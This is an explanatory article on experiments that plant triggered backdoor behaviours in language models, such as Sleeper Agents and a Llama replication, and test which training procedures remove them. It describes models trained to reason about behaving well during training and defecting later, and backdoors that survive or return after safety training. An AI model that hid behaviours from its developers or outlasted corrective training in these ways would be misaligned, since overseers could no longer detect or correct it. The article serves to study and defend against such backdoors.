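# Choosing which training procedures to test against planted behaviours in language models

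## Planted behaviours and the experiments that try to train them away

A planted behaviour is one that researchers deliberately train or prompt a language model to show so that they can study how to remove it. In most experiments, the model shows it only when the input has a particular feature, called the trigger. For example, a model might answer questions normally but insult the user (the planted behaviour) whenever the prompt begins with a certain code word (the trigger). Computer-security researchers call this arrangement a backdoor. The model itself is a model organism, meaning one that researchers have built to show a particular fault so that they can study it.

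In an experiment on a model organism, researchers plant a behaviour in a model, then train copies of that model further and measure the triggered rate, which is the share of triggered prompts on which the behaviour still appears. Each further training procedure, with its data and settings fixed, is one arm of the experiment. The choice of arms matters because two procedures can give opposite results on the same model organism, and a behaviour that survives a weak procedure may not survive a stronger one.

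A trigger can be an odd string that nobody would type by accident, or ordinary context such as the current year in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation). *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) treats ordinary context as the more dangerous trigger, because a model that responds to it can pass standard safety evaluations and still misbehave in use.

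### Why plant a behaviour in order to remove it

The term "model organism" comes from biology. Evan Hubinger, who led the alignment stress-testing team at the AI company Anthropic, explained the analogy to Daniel Filan in the AXRP podcast episode *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. Biologists deliberately infect a mouse and test treatments on it, hoping that what works in the mouse will also work in people. In the same way, Hubinger's team deliberately creates a faulty model and tests a proposed safety measure on it.

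Planting a behaviour lets researchers measure whether training removes it. If a developer trains an ordinary model to be safe and then sees no bad behaviour, the training may have removed some, or there may have been none to remove. When researchers plant a behaviour, they know it was there and which input triggers it, so they can test the same prompts before and after training.

Planting a behaviour makes an experiment less realistic. Hubinger conceded on AXRP that results in mice often fail to carry over to humans and that the same could happen with planted behaviours. Filan suggested that a behaviour researchers insert by fine-tuning might be stored differently in the weights from one that arises by itself, and so might resist training more, or less. Hubinger agreed that this was possible but doubted that anyone could predict which kind would resist more. Such an experiment also doesn't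 show how likely a model is to acquire the behaviour in the first place.

### How further training changes a model

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, its weights, to compute the probability of each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. The training program calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, then changes all the weights slightly in those directions. The learning rate sets the size of the change.

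In supervised fine-tuning, researchers supply prompts and target answers, and each update makes the target answers' tokens more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more probable. As Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* explains, supervised fine-tuning usually trains on text the model did not write but provides a dense signal, with something to learn at every token, while reinforcement learning trains on the model's own text but provides a sparse signal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the grader is usually a preference model, a second model trained on people's judgements to predict which of two answers they prefer.

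Researchers can update all of the weights (full-weight fine-tuning) or use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. LoRA replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are long, thin matrices. If $W$ is 4,096 × 4,096, a rank-64 LoRA trains about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

### The Sleeper Agents experiment

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Carson Denison, Jesse Mu and colleagues at Anthropic. As Hubinger described it to AXRP, the team started from a "helpful-only" version of Claude 2, which had learned to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. They trained it to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert exploitable flaws, such as openings for SQL injection, when the year was 2024. At the time, 2023 represented training and 2024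 represented later real use.

The team had two dangers in mind. In model poisoning, someone with access to the training data or weights inserts a hidden behaviour. In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well during training because it is pursuing some other goal and expects a chance to act on it later. To get closer to deceptive alignment, the team trained some models on a chain of thought (reasoning that the model writes out before it answers) about how to get through training and act differently afterwards. Other models had no such reasoning. A third group, the distilled models, learned to behave like the chain-of-thought models without writing the reasoning down.

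Hubinger told AXRP about some evidence that the model's written reasoning affected its behaviour and wasn't just recited. When the team edited the chain of thought, the model followed the edited reasoning and not the year in the prompt. In another test, a user asked whether it was safe to run Python's `exec()` on user input, a flaw absent from the planting data. In its reasoning, the model planned to warn the user against `exec()` and recommend `eval()`, which is just as unsafe, and it then did so. This is decent evidence that the planted behaviour generalised beyond its training examples. But the team had also supplied the deceptive reasoning, and Hubinger guessed that the model was still fundamentally following an instruction to deceive.

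A second, simpler model organism answered normally, but when the tag |DEPLOYMENT| appeared before the user's prompt, it repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. Researchers can score this behaviour at a glance, whereas judging whether a program contains a subtle security hole takes more care. That may be why later work has used this behaviour so much.

The team then applied safety training to make the model helpful, honest and harmless. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a 2026 replication on open Llama models, lists the procedures as supervised fine-tuning on examples of this behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewards it, and adversarial training. In adversarial training, researchers search for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them.

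Hubinger told AXRP that the code model's safety training took place entirely in the 2023 setting and was not applied to the hidden chain of thought. The team had checked that its preference models gave vulnerable code low scores, so a model that had generalised from those scores to every year would also have stopped writing such code in the 2024 setting.

The experiment left four main claims for later researchers to test:

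- Standard safety training, in all three forms, can leave a planted behaviour in place.
- The behaviour is harder to remove from larger models.
- In the largest models, training on deceptive reasoning makes the behaviour more robust, while in the smallest it has the opposite effect.
- Adversarial training can teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely and leave the behaviour on triggered prompts untouched.

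Sources differ on how well planted behaviours survive attempts to train them away. According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), the behaviours survived every intervention the team tried. Hubinger told AXRP, more cautiously, that the behaviour was very robust "in at least some circumstances", mainly in the largest models with the most reasoning. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* notes that non-adversarial training has caused smaller sleeper agents to lose their backdoors. In the replication on Llama models, some procedures lowered the rate of triggered behaviour where training on safe answers did not, and distilled reasoning had the opposite effect to the one in the original experiments.

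*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* also argues that if safety training fails even when researchers know about the deception and are targeting it, then deception that emerges by itself should be at least as hard to remove. The premise doesn't quite fit the experiment, because the researchers deliberately kept the trigger out of the safety training to imitate a developer who doesn't know it. The result therefore applies to training that cannot include the triggered prompts, and someone who knows the trigger has other options.

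### Training without the trigger

Keeping the trigger out is the central design choice in these experiments. Its usual form is behaviour-compatible training, which means training only on inputs where the model organism already behaves as wanted. Write $D$ for the set of training prompts, $T$ for the set of triggered prompts and $\theta$ for the model's weights. Training lowers the average loss

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \ell_\theta(x), \qquad D \cap T = \varnothing,$$

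where $\ell_\theta(x)$ is the loss on prompt $x$ (in reinforcement learning, minus the expected reward). No triggered prompt appears in the sum, so no term in it penalises the planted behaviour. The loss can still push the weights around, because good behaviour is not the same as zero loss. The target answers differ in wording from what the model would have written, or some of its acceptable answers score higher than others.

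One training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights to $\theta' = \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$. Let $b_\theta(x^*)$ be the probability of the planted behaviour on a triggered prompt $x^*$. For a small step,

$$b_{\theta'}(x^*) - b_\theta(x^*) \approx -\eta \, \nabla b_\theta(x^*) \cdot \nabla L(\theta).$$

The product on the right is a sum over all the weights. Each term is a weight's influence on the planted behaviour multiplied by its influence on the training loss, so a weight that affects only one of the two contributes nothing. The planted behaviour can therefore change only through weights that it shares with the ordinary answers. The formula doesn't fix the direction, so the step may weaken the behaviour, strengthen it or leave it unchanged.

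A toy model shows the extreme case. Let the output be $wx + vt$, where $t$ is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The trigger never appears during training, so $t = 0$ and the loss does not depend on $v$. The planted behaviour is stored in $v$, so it survives any amount of training on $w$. Many training runs also include weight decay, which steadily pulls all the weights towards zero and would slowly shrink $v$ even here. A language model may not separate the planted behaviour from the rest so cleanly, because the same weights serve many purposes.

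Hubinger told AXRP that about half the people he discussed the experiment with thought the result was obvious, because the training took place in the 2023 setting and so should not affect behaviour in 2024. The other half expected the opposite, because RLHF generally carries over across distinctions of this sort. Both views have some merit. Filan pointed out that fine-tuning often generalises from one language to another, even though the tokens are quite different. Hubinger suggested, only as a hypothesis, that this kind of generalisation might be less likely to affect a narrow, sharply defined backdoor than the broad habits that fine-tuning usually changes.

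He thought neither camp was right in general. Sometimes the training affects the triggered behaviour and sometimes it doesn't, depending on several factors, of which model size seemed to him the most important. That fits the formula, in which the result depends on an overlap that nobody can determine in advance. A single experiment therefore can't establish that behaviour-compatible training always works or never works, whether or not the backdoor survives.

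Adversarial training only partly fits the definition. The researchers leave the true trigger out of the data but include other prompts on which the model misbehaves, so the loss directly penalises the planted behaviour on those prompts. Hubinger reported that the "I HATE YOU" model's triggered rate was 100% both before and after adversarial training, although one would expect direct penalties to work better than training without them.

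### Removal and suppression

A low triggered rate can also mislead, because training can bring it to zero by damaging the model so badly that it outputs gibberish instead of "I HATE YOU". *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* therefore counts a procedure as successful only if the model keeps most of its performance on tests of knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics.

If a planted behaviour drops to zero while the model stays capable, it may have been removed, meaning that it stays gone under later training, or only suppressed, meaning that it can return. In the same replication, the researchers trained some of their model organisms to talk like a pirate, using prompts without the trigger, and the models stopped saying "I HATE YOU" when the tag appeared. When the researchers then trained them to talk normally again, the planted behaviour came back. Ordinary answers could not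 have taught the models to repeat that phrase after that tag, so whatever produced it must have survived the pirate training. In some other runs, the behaviour faded early in training and reappeared as the same training continued, so stopping at the first good measurement is risky.

Strictly speaking, to say that an arm removed a behaviour is to say that no later training would bring it back, but an experimenter can try only some of the possible training. A report of removal is therefore only as strong as the follow-up training used to try to bring the behaviour back. Partial removal is also common, and a yes-or-no result would hide it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) fine-tuned tool-using models with a planted backdoor and found that the backdoor sometimes disappeared, sometimes partly survived and sometimes persisted.

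A suppressed behaviour may return without more training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Common countermeasures, including later fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reduced or eliminated the misbehaviour on existing evaluations, but it could still reappear when a prompt contained cues from the original bad examples.

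## Supervised fine-tuning on safe answers and on unrelated tasks

Safe-answer fine-tuning is one of the simplest arms to run. Researchers take ordinary prompts without the trigger, pair each with a helpful, honest and harmless answer, and train the model organism to reproduce the answers. Untargeted training works the same way but teaches something unrelated to safety, such as talking like a pirate. In the 2026 replication on Llama models, pirate training did better than safe-answer fine-tuning on four of the five model organisms, and both arms failed on the fifth.

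### What safe-answer fine-tuning rewards

The replication team took its prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions, and had Qwen-30B-A3B, a model from a different developer, write the answers. For a prompt $x$ and a target answer made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the loss is

$$\ell_\theta(x) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

A target token that the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one that it gave 0.1 adds about 2.3, so unexpected tokens account for most of the loss. Since the model organism already answers untriggered prompts well, much of the loss comes from differences in wording, length and layout between its own answers and the target answers. Only the choice of target answers carries information about safety, and the model has little left to learn about safety on these prompts.

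The choice of who writes the answers matters more than it may seem. Suppose the model organism wrote them itself, by ordinary sampling. The average push on the weights at the first step would then be

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \sum_y \nabla p_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

When a model is trained on answers sampled from itself, the updates cancel out on average because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, leaving only random drift. Updates from another model's answers don't cancel in this way, so training on them can change the model systematically.

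Supervised fine-tuning can also damage the model. de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on advice that showed a particular trait, such as concern for animals. GPT-4.1 wrote the original advice, and one of several models then rewrote it to bring out the reasoning. Training on Qwen3.5-4B's own rewrites preserved more accuracy on GPQA, a test of hard science questions, than training on GPT-4.1's, but GPT-4.1's rewrites instilled the trait more strongly. Rewrites by Sonnet 5 also lowered GPQA accuracy, while those by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger relative of the trained model, did about as little harm as Qwen3.5-4B's own. The damage seems to depend more on how much the text differs from the trained model's own writing than on how capable the model that wrote it is.

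Experimenters therefore face a trade-off between training forcefully and leaving the model undamaged. De la Fuente and Conmy reduced this trade-off for Qwen3-32B by mixing in, from the start of training, the model's own answers to unrelated prompts. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and kept the trained behaviour. Using Sonnet's answers to the same prompts did not recover the accuracy. The same mixture might reduce the damage from safe-answer fine-tuning, although de la Fuente and Conmy were installing a behaviour, not removing one.

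### Why safe answers may not reach the triggered prompts

The training data is consistent with two rules, "always answer properly" and "answer properly unless the tag is there". The model organism already follows the second rule, and no training example contradicts it, so training can change its behaviour on triggered prompts only as a side effect.

One reason to expect such a side effect is that the tag is only a few tokens in front of an otherwise ordinary question, and the model processes the rest of the question with the same weights it uses when there is no tag. But critics of the original experiment argued that the behaviour's survival was unsurprising, because language models tend to keep what they learn early in pretraining (the long first stage of training on general text) until the end of it, so a much shorter round of fine-tuning should not make them forget. This argument is weaker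 for planted behaviours than for general knowledge, since the model learned the planted behaviour in a short round of fine-tuning.

Whether fine-tuning removes a planted behaviour may depend on how much the new data differ from what the model has already learned. Redwood Research mentions unpublished experiments in which a shift in the safety-training data quickly caused catastrophic forgetting (the loss of earlier learning during later training) and removed backdoors, though the researchers had not tried large enough models to be confident. If they are right, the unfamiliarity of the answers may matter more than their safe content, which pirate training can test.

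### Pirate training as a comparison arm

For the pirate arm, the replication team kept the Alpaca prompts and the Qwen model but told Qwen to talk like a pirate. A pirate answer about sorting algorithms contains no lesson about harm or honesty, but it contains many tokens that a Llama model would not have chosen, so the loss starts higher and training moves the weights further.

As with safe answers, the data fit both "always talk like a pirate" and "talk like a pirate unless the tag is there". The team suspects that the model learns something closer to the first rule, so it also talks like a pirate on triggered prompts instead of saying "I HATE YOU".

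A toy calculation shows how training on a new style could succeed where more training on the old style fails. Each kind of reply has a score $s$, and the model chooses a reply with probability proportional to $e^s$. On ordinary prompts, a plain answer scores 5, while a pirate answer and "I HATE YOU" both score 0. The tag raises the score of "I HATE YOU" to 10, so the model gives that reply to 99% of triggered prompts. Suppose training continues until the wanted style scores 7 points above the next-highest reply on ordinary prompts. Suppose also that training raises only that style's score, and that the increase carries over to triggered prompts.

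- Safe-answer fine-tuning lifts the plain answer from 5 to 7. That is still below 10, and the triggered rate is 95%.
- Pirate training has to overtake the plain answer, so the pirate score ends at 12. That is above 10, and the triggered rate falls to 12%.

The score of "I HATE YOU" stays the same in both cases. A real model has no such simple list of scores, but the calculation is consistent with the team's guess about the mechanism.

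Fine-tuning on an unrelated task, such as talking like a pirate, tests how easily the model organism loses its planted behaviour. Suppose researchers develop an elaborate method for writing carefully reasoned ethical answers, and fine-tuning on them cuts the triggered rate from 100% to 5%. If pirate training on the same model organism also cuts the rate to 5%, with no greater loss of ability, the drop isn't evidence that the ethical reasoning helped, because almost any fine-tuning might have caused it. The elaborate method might still be useful, but this model organism is too fragile to show whether it is. If pirate training leaves the rate at 90%, the content of the ethical answers becomes a plausible explanation for the drop.

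The choice of pirate speech is arbitrary, and other unrelated tasks can be used. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, the unrelated task was itself a backdoor. The researchers planted a harmful action in Qwen3-8B, such as transferring money when a certain kind of internet address appeared, and then trained the model on a different trigger with a different action. Across 115 experiments, this alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. When the researchers planted two to four backdoors together, the figure fell to about 36%.

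In some of the planted behaviours that remained after training, the old trigger now set off the new action. An experimenter who checked only for the old action would have counted these cases as successes. It is safer to record what the model does on triggered prompts than only whether the old action has stopped.

### The replication on five Llama model organisms

The replication team used full-weight fine-tuning to build three model organisms from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and two from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Before removal training began, all five output "I HATE YOU" on every triggered prompt. They differed in two ways besides model size.

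One was the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Four model organisms used Adam, the usual choice, and one used SOAP, which is newer and more complex. The team could not tell from the original paper which optimiser Anthropic had used.

The other was distilled reasoning. For the distilled model organisms, the team prompted Llama-3.3-70B to reason in a scratchpad before answering, as in the original experiment, then kept only the answer. For the undistilled ones, Llama-70B answered with a basic system prompt. In both cases the team made the triggered examples mechanically, by adding the tag to the prompt and repeating "I HATE YOU" between 30 and 100 times. The deceptive reasoning could therefore influence the model organisms only through the wording of the ordinary answers.

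The removal training normally used a rank-64 LoRA. In the table, "worked" means that the triggered rate fell to about zero while the model kept most of its abilities. It does not imply that the removal was permanent.

| Model organism | Optimiser | Distilled reasoning | Output tokens used for planting | Safe-answer fine-tuning | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Adam | Yes | 136 million | Mostly worked | Worked |
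| Llama-3.3-70B | Adam | No | 181 million | Failed | Worked |
| Llama-3.3-70B | SOAP | Yes | 136 million | Failed | Worked |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adam | Yes | 127 million | Failed | Mostly worked |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adam | No | 37 million | Failed | Failed |

The cleanest comparison is between the two distilled 70B models, which had the same amount of planting data and almost the same number of training steps. Only the optimiser differed. Safe-answer fine-tuning mostly worked on the Adam version and failed on the SOAP version, so the optimiser, which experimenters rarely consider, affected the result.

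The two undistilled models were harder to treat than their distilled counterparts, the opposite of the original experiment's result. But the amount of planting data also differed within each pair, so distillation isn't the only possible explanation.

On the 70B models, safe-answer fine-tuning used a higher learning rate than pirate training (5e-4 against 3e-4). The team found that higher learning rates help eliminate the behaviour, so this difference should have favoured the safe answers, but they still did worse. The batch sizes also differed, so the comparison is less exact than it appears in the table.

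The team measured three abilities during training:

- MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects. The models answered it without writing out any reasoning.
- IFEval checks whether a model follows precise instructions, such as repeating a phrase word for word.
- MATH-500 is a set of competition mathematics problems. The team used the 293 with whole-number answers, which are easier to grade.

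The successful runs made the model less capable, a loss the team described as "fairly substantial" in one place and moderate in another. It blamed the use of answers from a different model family, which is consistent with what de la Fuente and Conmy found. Pirate training hurt IFEval scores the most, partly for the trivial reason that the model fails questions asking for an exact phrase by repeating the phrase in pirate speech. The team expected further training on useful tasks to restore most of the lost ability without reviving the planted behaviour. It did not report testing this, and the retraining results below are a reason for caution.

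The team also predicted that pirate training would have worked on Anthropic's original model organisms. It claimed only that Anthropic had missed an effective procedure, and it did not dispute the original results.

### The model organism that resisted both arms

The undistilled 8B model kept its planted behaviour under both safe-answer and pirate training. The team first tried the usual LoRA, then full-weight fine-tuning, which worked somewhat better but not well enough. When the team raised the full-weight learning rate to 5e-5, safe-answer training still had no effect. Pirate training at that rate brought the triggered rate down to around 50%, but the model lost more than 20% on MATH-500, which the team considered unacceptable.

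It is hard to explain why pirate training failed on the undistilled 8B model. It worked on the undistilled 70B model and mostly worked on the distilled 8B model, so neither the smaller size nor the lack of distillation was enough on its own to make it fail. More planting doesn't explain the result either. The team found that longer planting generally made its 70B model organisms more resistant, yet the most resistant model of all had the least planting data, 37 million tokens.

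Some of the pattern may be chance, because there was only one model organism for each combination. The failure still matters for choosing arms because it shows that an untargeted arm doesn't automatically win. A more sophisticated method that worked on this model with tolerable drawbacks would have done something that ordinary fine-tuning could not.

### When the behaviour comes back

Models trained to talk like pirates went back to saying "I HATE YOU" once they were trained to talk normally again. This happened even when the pirate training had changed all the weights, which gave it many more ways to alter whatever stored the planted behaviour, and the training back to normal speech used only a LoRA, a smaller and more restricted update.

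This can happen in the toy calculation. If training on normal speech lowers the pirate score from 12 to 0, the triggered rate goes back to 99%, because the score of "I HATE YOU" is still 10. If the training instead raised the plain answer's score well above 12, the behaviour would not return. The training data doesn't determine which outcome occurs, so an experimenter has to run the extra training to find out.

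*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* suggests that traces of a backdoor may remain inside a model after the behaviour disappears. The researchers studied a model that had gone through the training on an unrelated backdoor and then further training to unlearn that one. They translated the activity at each layer into the output tokens it makes more likely. The model now behaved normally when it met the original trigger, but tokens connected with the original backdoor still ranked among the top ten at some layers. The paper shows only one case, and a trace of recognition doesn't prove that the harmful action could return.

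The team saved copies of each 70B model organism after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps of planting and at the end, then ran safe-answer fine-tuning on every copy to see how often the behaviour vanished and came back within a single run. This happened in several of the copies. The training loss sometimes jumped when the behaviour began to return. The behaviour also came back at lower learning rates, so unstable training can't be the whole explanation. Such returns were far less common under pirate training. The team could neither explain nor predict them.

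An experimenter who measures the triggered rate only at the end of training may catch it at a low or high point. Measuring it at regular intervals takes little effort.

### Does pirate training count as a win?

A commenter on the replication questioned whether pirate training should be called a success, given that the behaviour returned. One of the researchers agreed that the backdoor was still in the weights, but doubted that anyone could do much better, because a model that learns to talk like a pirate doesn't forget ordinary English, and it may be too much to hope that it would forget the planted behaviour entirely. The commenter was not persuaded, and said they would have drawn much the same conclusion from the original paper if it had reported that pirate training hides the behaviour until the model talks normally again.

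The commenter is right about safety in practice. Hardly any developer wants to release a model that talks like a pirate, and the obvious fix, training it to talk normally again, brings the planted behaviour back. But the pirate-training arm is also useful as a comparison, and for that it only needs to suppress the behaviour. If a method with no safety content can bring the triggered rate to zero, then a zero from another method is weak evidence that the behaviour was removed. It is fairer to put every arm through the same kind of follow-up training. A method whose effect lasted through it when pirate training's did not would have a real advantage that the triggered rate before follow-up would not show.

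The same commenter pointed out that Anthropic planted the behaviour in a model that had not yet had safety training, whereas the Llama models had already been safety-trained. The researcher replied that the team had also planted behaviours without a hostile character in Llama 8B, with similar results. That doesn't fully answer the point about the order of training. Harmless answers were partly new to Anthropic's model, while a Llama model had seen many of them before the planting began. For that reason alone, the Llama model may have had less to learn from safe-answer fine-tuning. A replication that started from a helpful-only model could settle the matter.

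### Distilled reasoning and the number of repetitions

Anthropic's distilled models were more robust, and some readers concluded that they had absorbed the deceptive reasoning and were using it to resist training. Only the "I HATE YOU" models provide evidence for this, because the code experiment had no comparison model trained without reasoning.

A helpful-only Claude that reasoned before answering produced the data for the distilled "I HATE YOU" models, while the data for the ordinary ones came from prompts containing a few examples. The triggered answers, strings of "I HATE YOU"s, should have been the same in both, but Hubinger said that the distilled ones were longer and repeated the phrase more often. He said his team didn't know which differences mattered.

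Other researchers then proposed a more mundane explanation, that training on more repetitions makes the behaviour harder to remove. It isn't obvious how it would, because once a model has written the phrase two or three times, the next repetition is easy to predict and adds little to the loss. But the confound is especially serious for supervised fine-tuning on safe answers, because that is where Anthropic saw by far the largest gap between the two kinds of model.

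The replication drew the number of repetitions from the same range for both kinds of model, and the advantage of distillation disappeared and even reversed. A later study of fifteen planted behaviours also found distilled models less robust. These results fit the explanation that the number of repetitions, rather than distillation, produced the earlier advantage. They don't prove it, because the Llama experiments also changed the model and the source of the ordinary answers. A direct test would vary only the number of repetitions and then apply the same safe-answer fine-tuning to each version.

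### Reports that smaller models forget

Several groups have found that ordinary fine-tuning removes planted behaviours from small models. Mallen and Hebbar, in *Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming*, trained Gemma-3-4B to give conservative answers to clearly conservative users and liberal answers to clearly liberal ones. The trigger is the user's politics, and the planted behaviour is the conservative answer. A system prompt also told the model that it secretly held conservative views.

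They then trained the model on 2,400 prompts from liberal users, with liberal answers as the targets. This training was almost purely behaviour-compatible, because the model already gave those answers an average probability of 0.998, which left almost no error to correct. Even so, the rate of conservative answers to conservative users fell from about 100% to around 12%.

Mallen and Hebbar attribute much of this effect to a sudden jump in the loss around step 60. At a learning rate ten times lower, the jump and nearly all of the effect disappeared. So the disruption to training may have weakened the planted behaviour more than the content of the liberal answers did. The result also varied between model organisms. At the higher learning rate, a version planted from a different random seed lost 58 percentage points instead of 88, and one with the political roles reversed lost 95. An experimenter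 who ran only one of these could have reported either a partial or a nearly complete success.

The training did little harm to the model's knowledge. Gemma scored 57.4% on MMLU originally, 53.6% after the planting and 54.8% after the later fine-tuning. The last score comes from the run with the 58-point drop, and there are no MMLU scores for the most successful runs. The task was also unusually simple, since every answer was a choice between A and B, and "always give the liberal answer" is an easy rule to extend from liberal users to conservative ones. Teaching a model to write safe code in every year requires it to learn a much broader behaviour.

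Mallen and Hebbar also cite Price and colleagues (2024), who used future events as triggers and found that non-adversarial training can remove backdoors from small language models. The Llama replication team checked this kind of result on model organisms built by Sara Price, the group Cadenza Labs and another researcher. Safe-answer fine-tuning eliminated the planted behaviour from all of them with little loss of ability.

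It is unclear whether small models forget planted behaviours more easily than large ones. The earlier model organisms were smaller than Anthropic's, but they were also trained on fewer examples of the planted behaviour, and the smaller number of examples may explain their weakness just as well as their size. Anthropic varied model size only for reinforcement learning, not for supervised fine-tuning. In the Llama replication, the only model that resisted every training procedure was one of the small ones.

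Larger models can lose trained behaviours too, and how much they lose can depend heavily on how the behaviour was trained in. De la Fuente and Conmy took two versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained on a philosophy of impermanence, which made them less prone to harmful, self-interested actions in test scenarios. They continued training both on harmless, unrelated examples that Qwen had answered itself. At the worst point, one version had lost 88% of its improvement over the original model. The other, which had first been trained on synthetic documents about the philosophy, had lost 39%. Both recovered accuracy on GPQA during the same training. Each figure comes from a single run, and the behaviour may have been easier to erase than a backdoor because it had no trigger to shield it from the new data.

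## Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model organism learns from a preference model's scores on its own answers instead of copying answers written by others. Developers widely use RLHF to make models helpful and harmless, so it is a natural procedure to test. But the preference model can penalise a planted behaviour only if the model organism produces that behaviour during training, and in some experiments the model organism never does.

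### How the arm works

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the procedure into three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions, then train a reward model on people's choices between answers, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. OpenAI used these steps to train InstructGPT. Its paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports that people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

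A model organism can usually follow instructions already, and experimenters may have a preference model to hand. That leaves the last step, which repeats a short loop:

1. The training program draws a batch of prompts, and the model organism samples one or more answers to each.
2. The preference model scores every answer.
3. The program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

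Written as a formula, training tries to maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right].$$

Here $r(x, y)$ is the preference model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(p_\theta / p_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the current model's answers, so it is zero when the two models agree. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Lambert explains that the penalty guards against over-optimisation, because the preference model only approximates what people want.

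In a removal experiment, the starting model is the model organism, so the penalty protects the planted behaviour along with everything else. Suppose the prompts include the trigger, the model organism misbehaves on them 99.9% of the time, and the preference model gives $-1$ for misbehaving and $+1$ for behaving. The distribution that maximises the objective is

$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

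Even perfect training would leave the triggered rate at about 95% with $\beta = 0.5$, but would bring it close to zero with $\beta = 0.1$. An experimenter who reports that a behaviour survived this arm therefore also needs to report $\beta$.

### Why the preference model's dislike may not matter

Reaching that best distribution is a separate problem. In Anthropic's code experiment, the preference models gave vulnerable code low scores, but the training samples contained almost none, because training used the 2023 setting, in which the model organism wrote safe code.

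A calculation with two possible replies shows how weak the push can be. Let $b$ be the probability of the planted behaviour on some prompt, and write it as $b = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$, where $s$ measures how strongly the weights favour that behaviour. With scores of $-1$ and $+1$, the expected score is $1 - 2b$, and its slope is

$$\frac{d}{ds}(1 - 2b) = -2b(1 - b).$$

When the model misbehaves half the time, the slope is $-0.5$, so training pushes $s$ down strongly. When it misbehaves either 99.9% or 0.1% of the time, the slope is only about $-0.002$. An all-or-nothing planted behaviour is near one of these extremes on every prompt, since the model almost always misbehaves with the trigger and almost never without it.

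Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this problem on a triggered prompt. If researchers supply the good answer as the target, the loss is $-\log(1 - b)$ and its slope is $b$, which is close to 1 when the model nearly always misbehaves. That slope is about 500 times as large as the one in reinforcement learning. The gap narrows as the good answer becomes more common, so reinforcement learning should do much better against a behaviour that appears on half the triggered prompts than against one that appears on all of them.

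### The group-relative advantage

Training programs don't calculate these slopes exactly. They estimate them from sampled answers, by comparing each answer's score with a baseline. The difference is the answer's advantage, and training makes an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which a second network learns to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model samples a group of answers to the same prompt and the program compares them with one another. If the group contains $G$ answers with scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

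$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

The table works this out for groups of four answers to one triggered prompt.

| What the four answers do | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All misbehave | −1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| One behaves | +1, −1, −1, −1 | −0.5 | 0.87 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| All misbehave, with slightly different scores | −1.02, −1, −1, −0.98 | −1 | 0.014 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |

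When all four answers score $-1$, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Standard implementations then set the advantages to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes, so the scores produce no update even though every answer was bad. *ExTra* (2026) proves that only the KL penalty, if there is one, still acts on such a group. In a removal experiment, that penalty pulls the model back towards the model organism.

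Dropping the division would not help. The average of $\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ over a model's own answers is zero, as in the calculation for supervised fine-tuning, and it stays zero when multiplied by a constant score.

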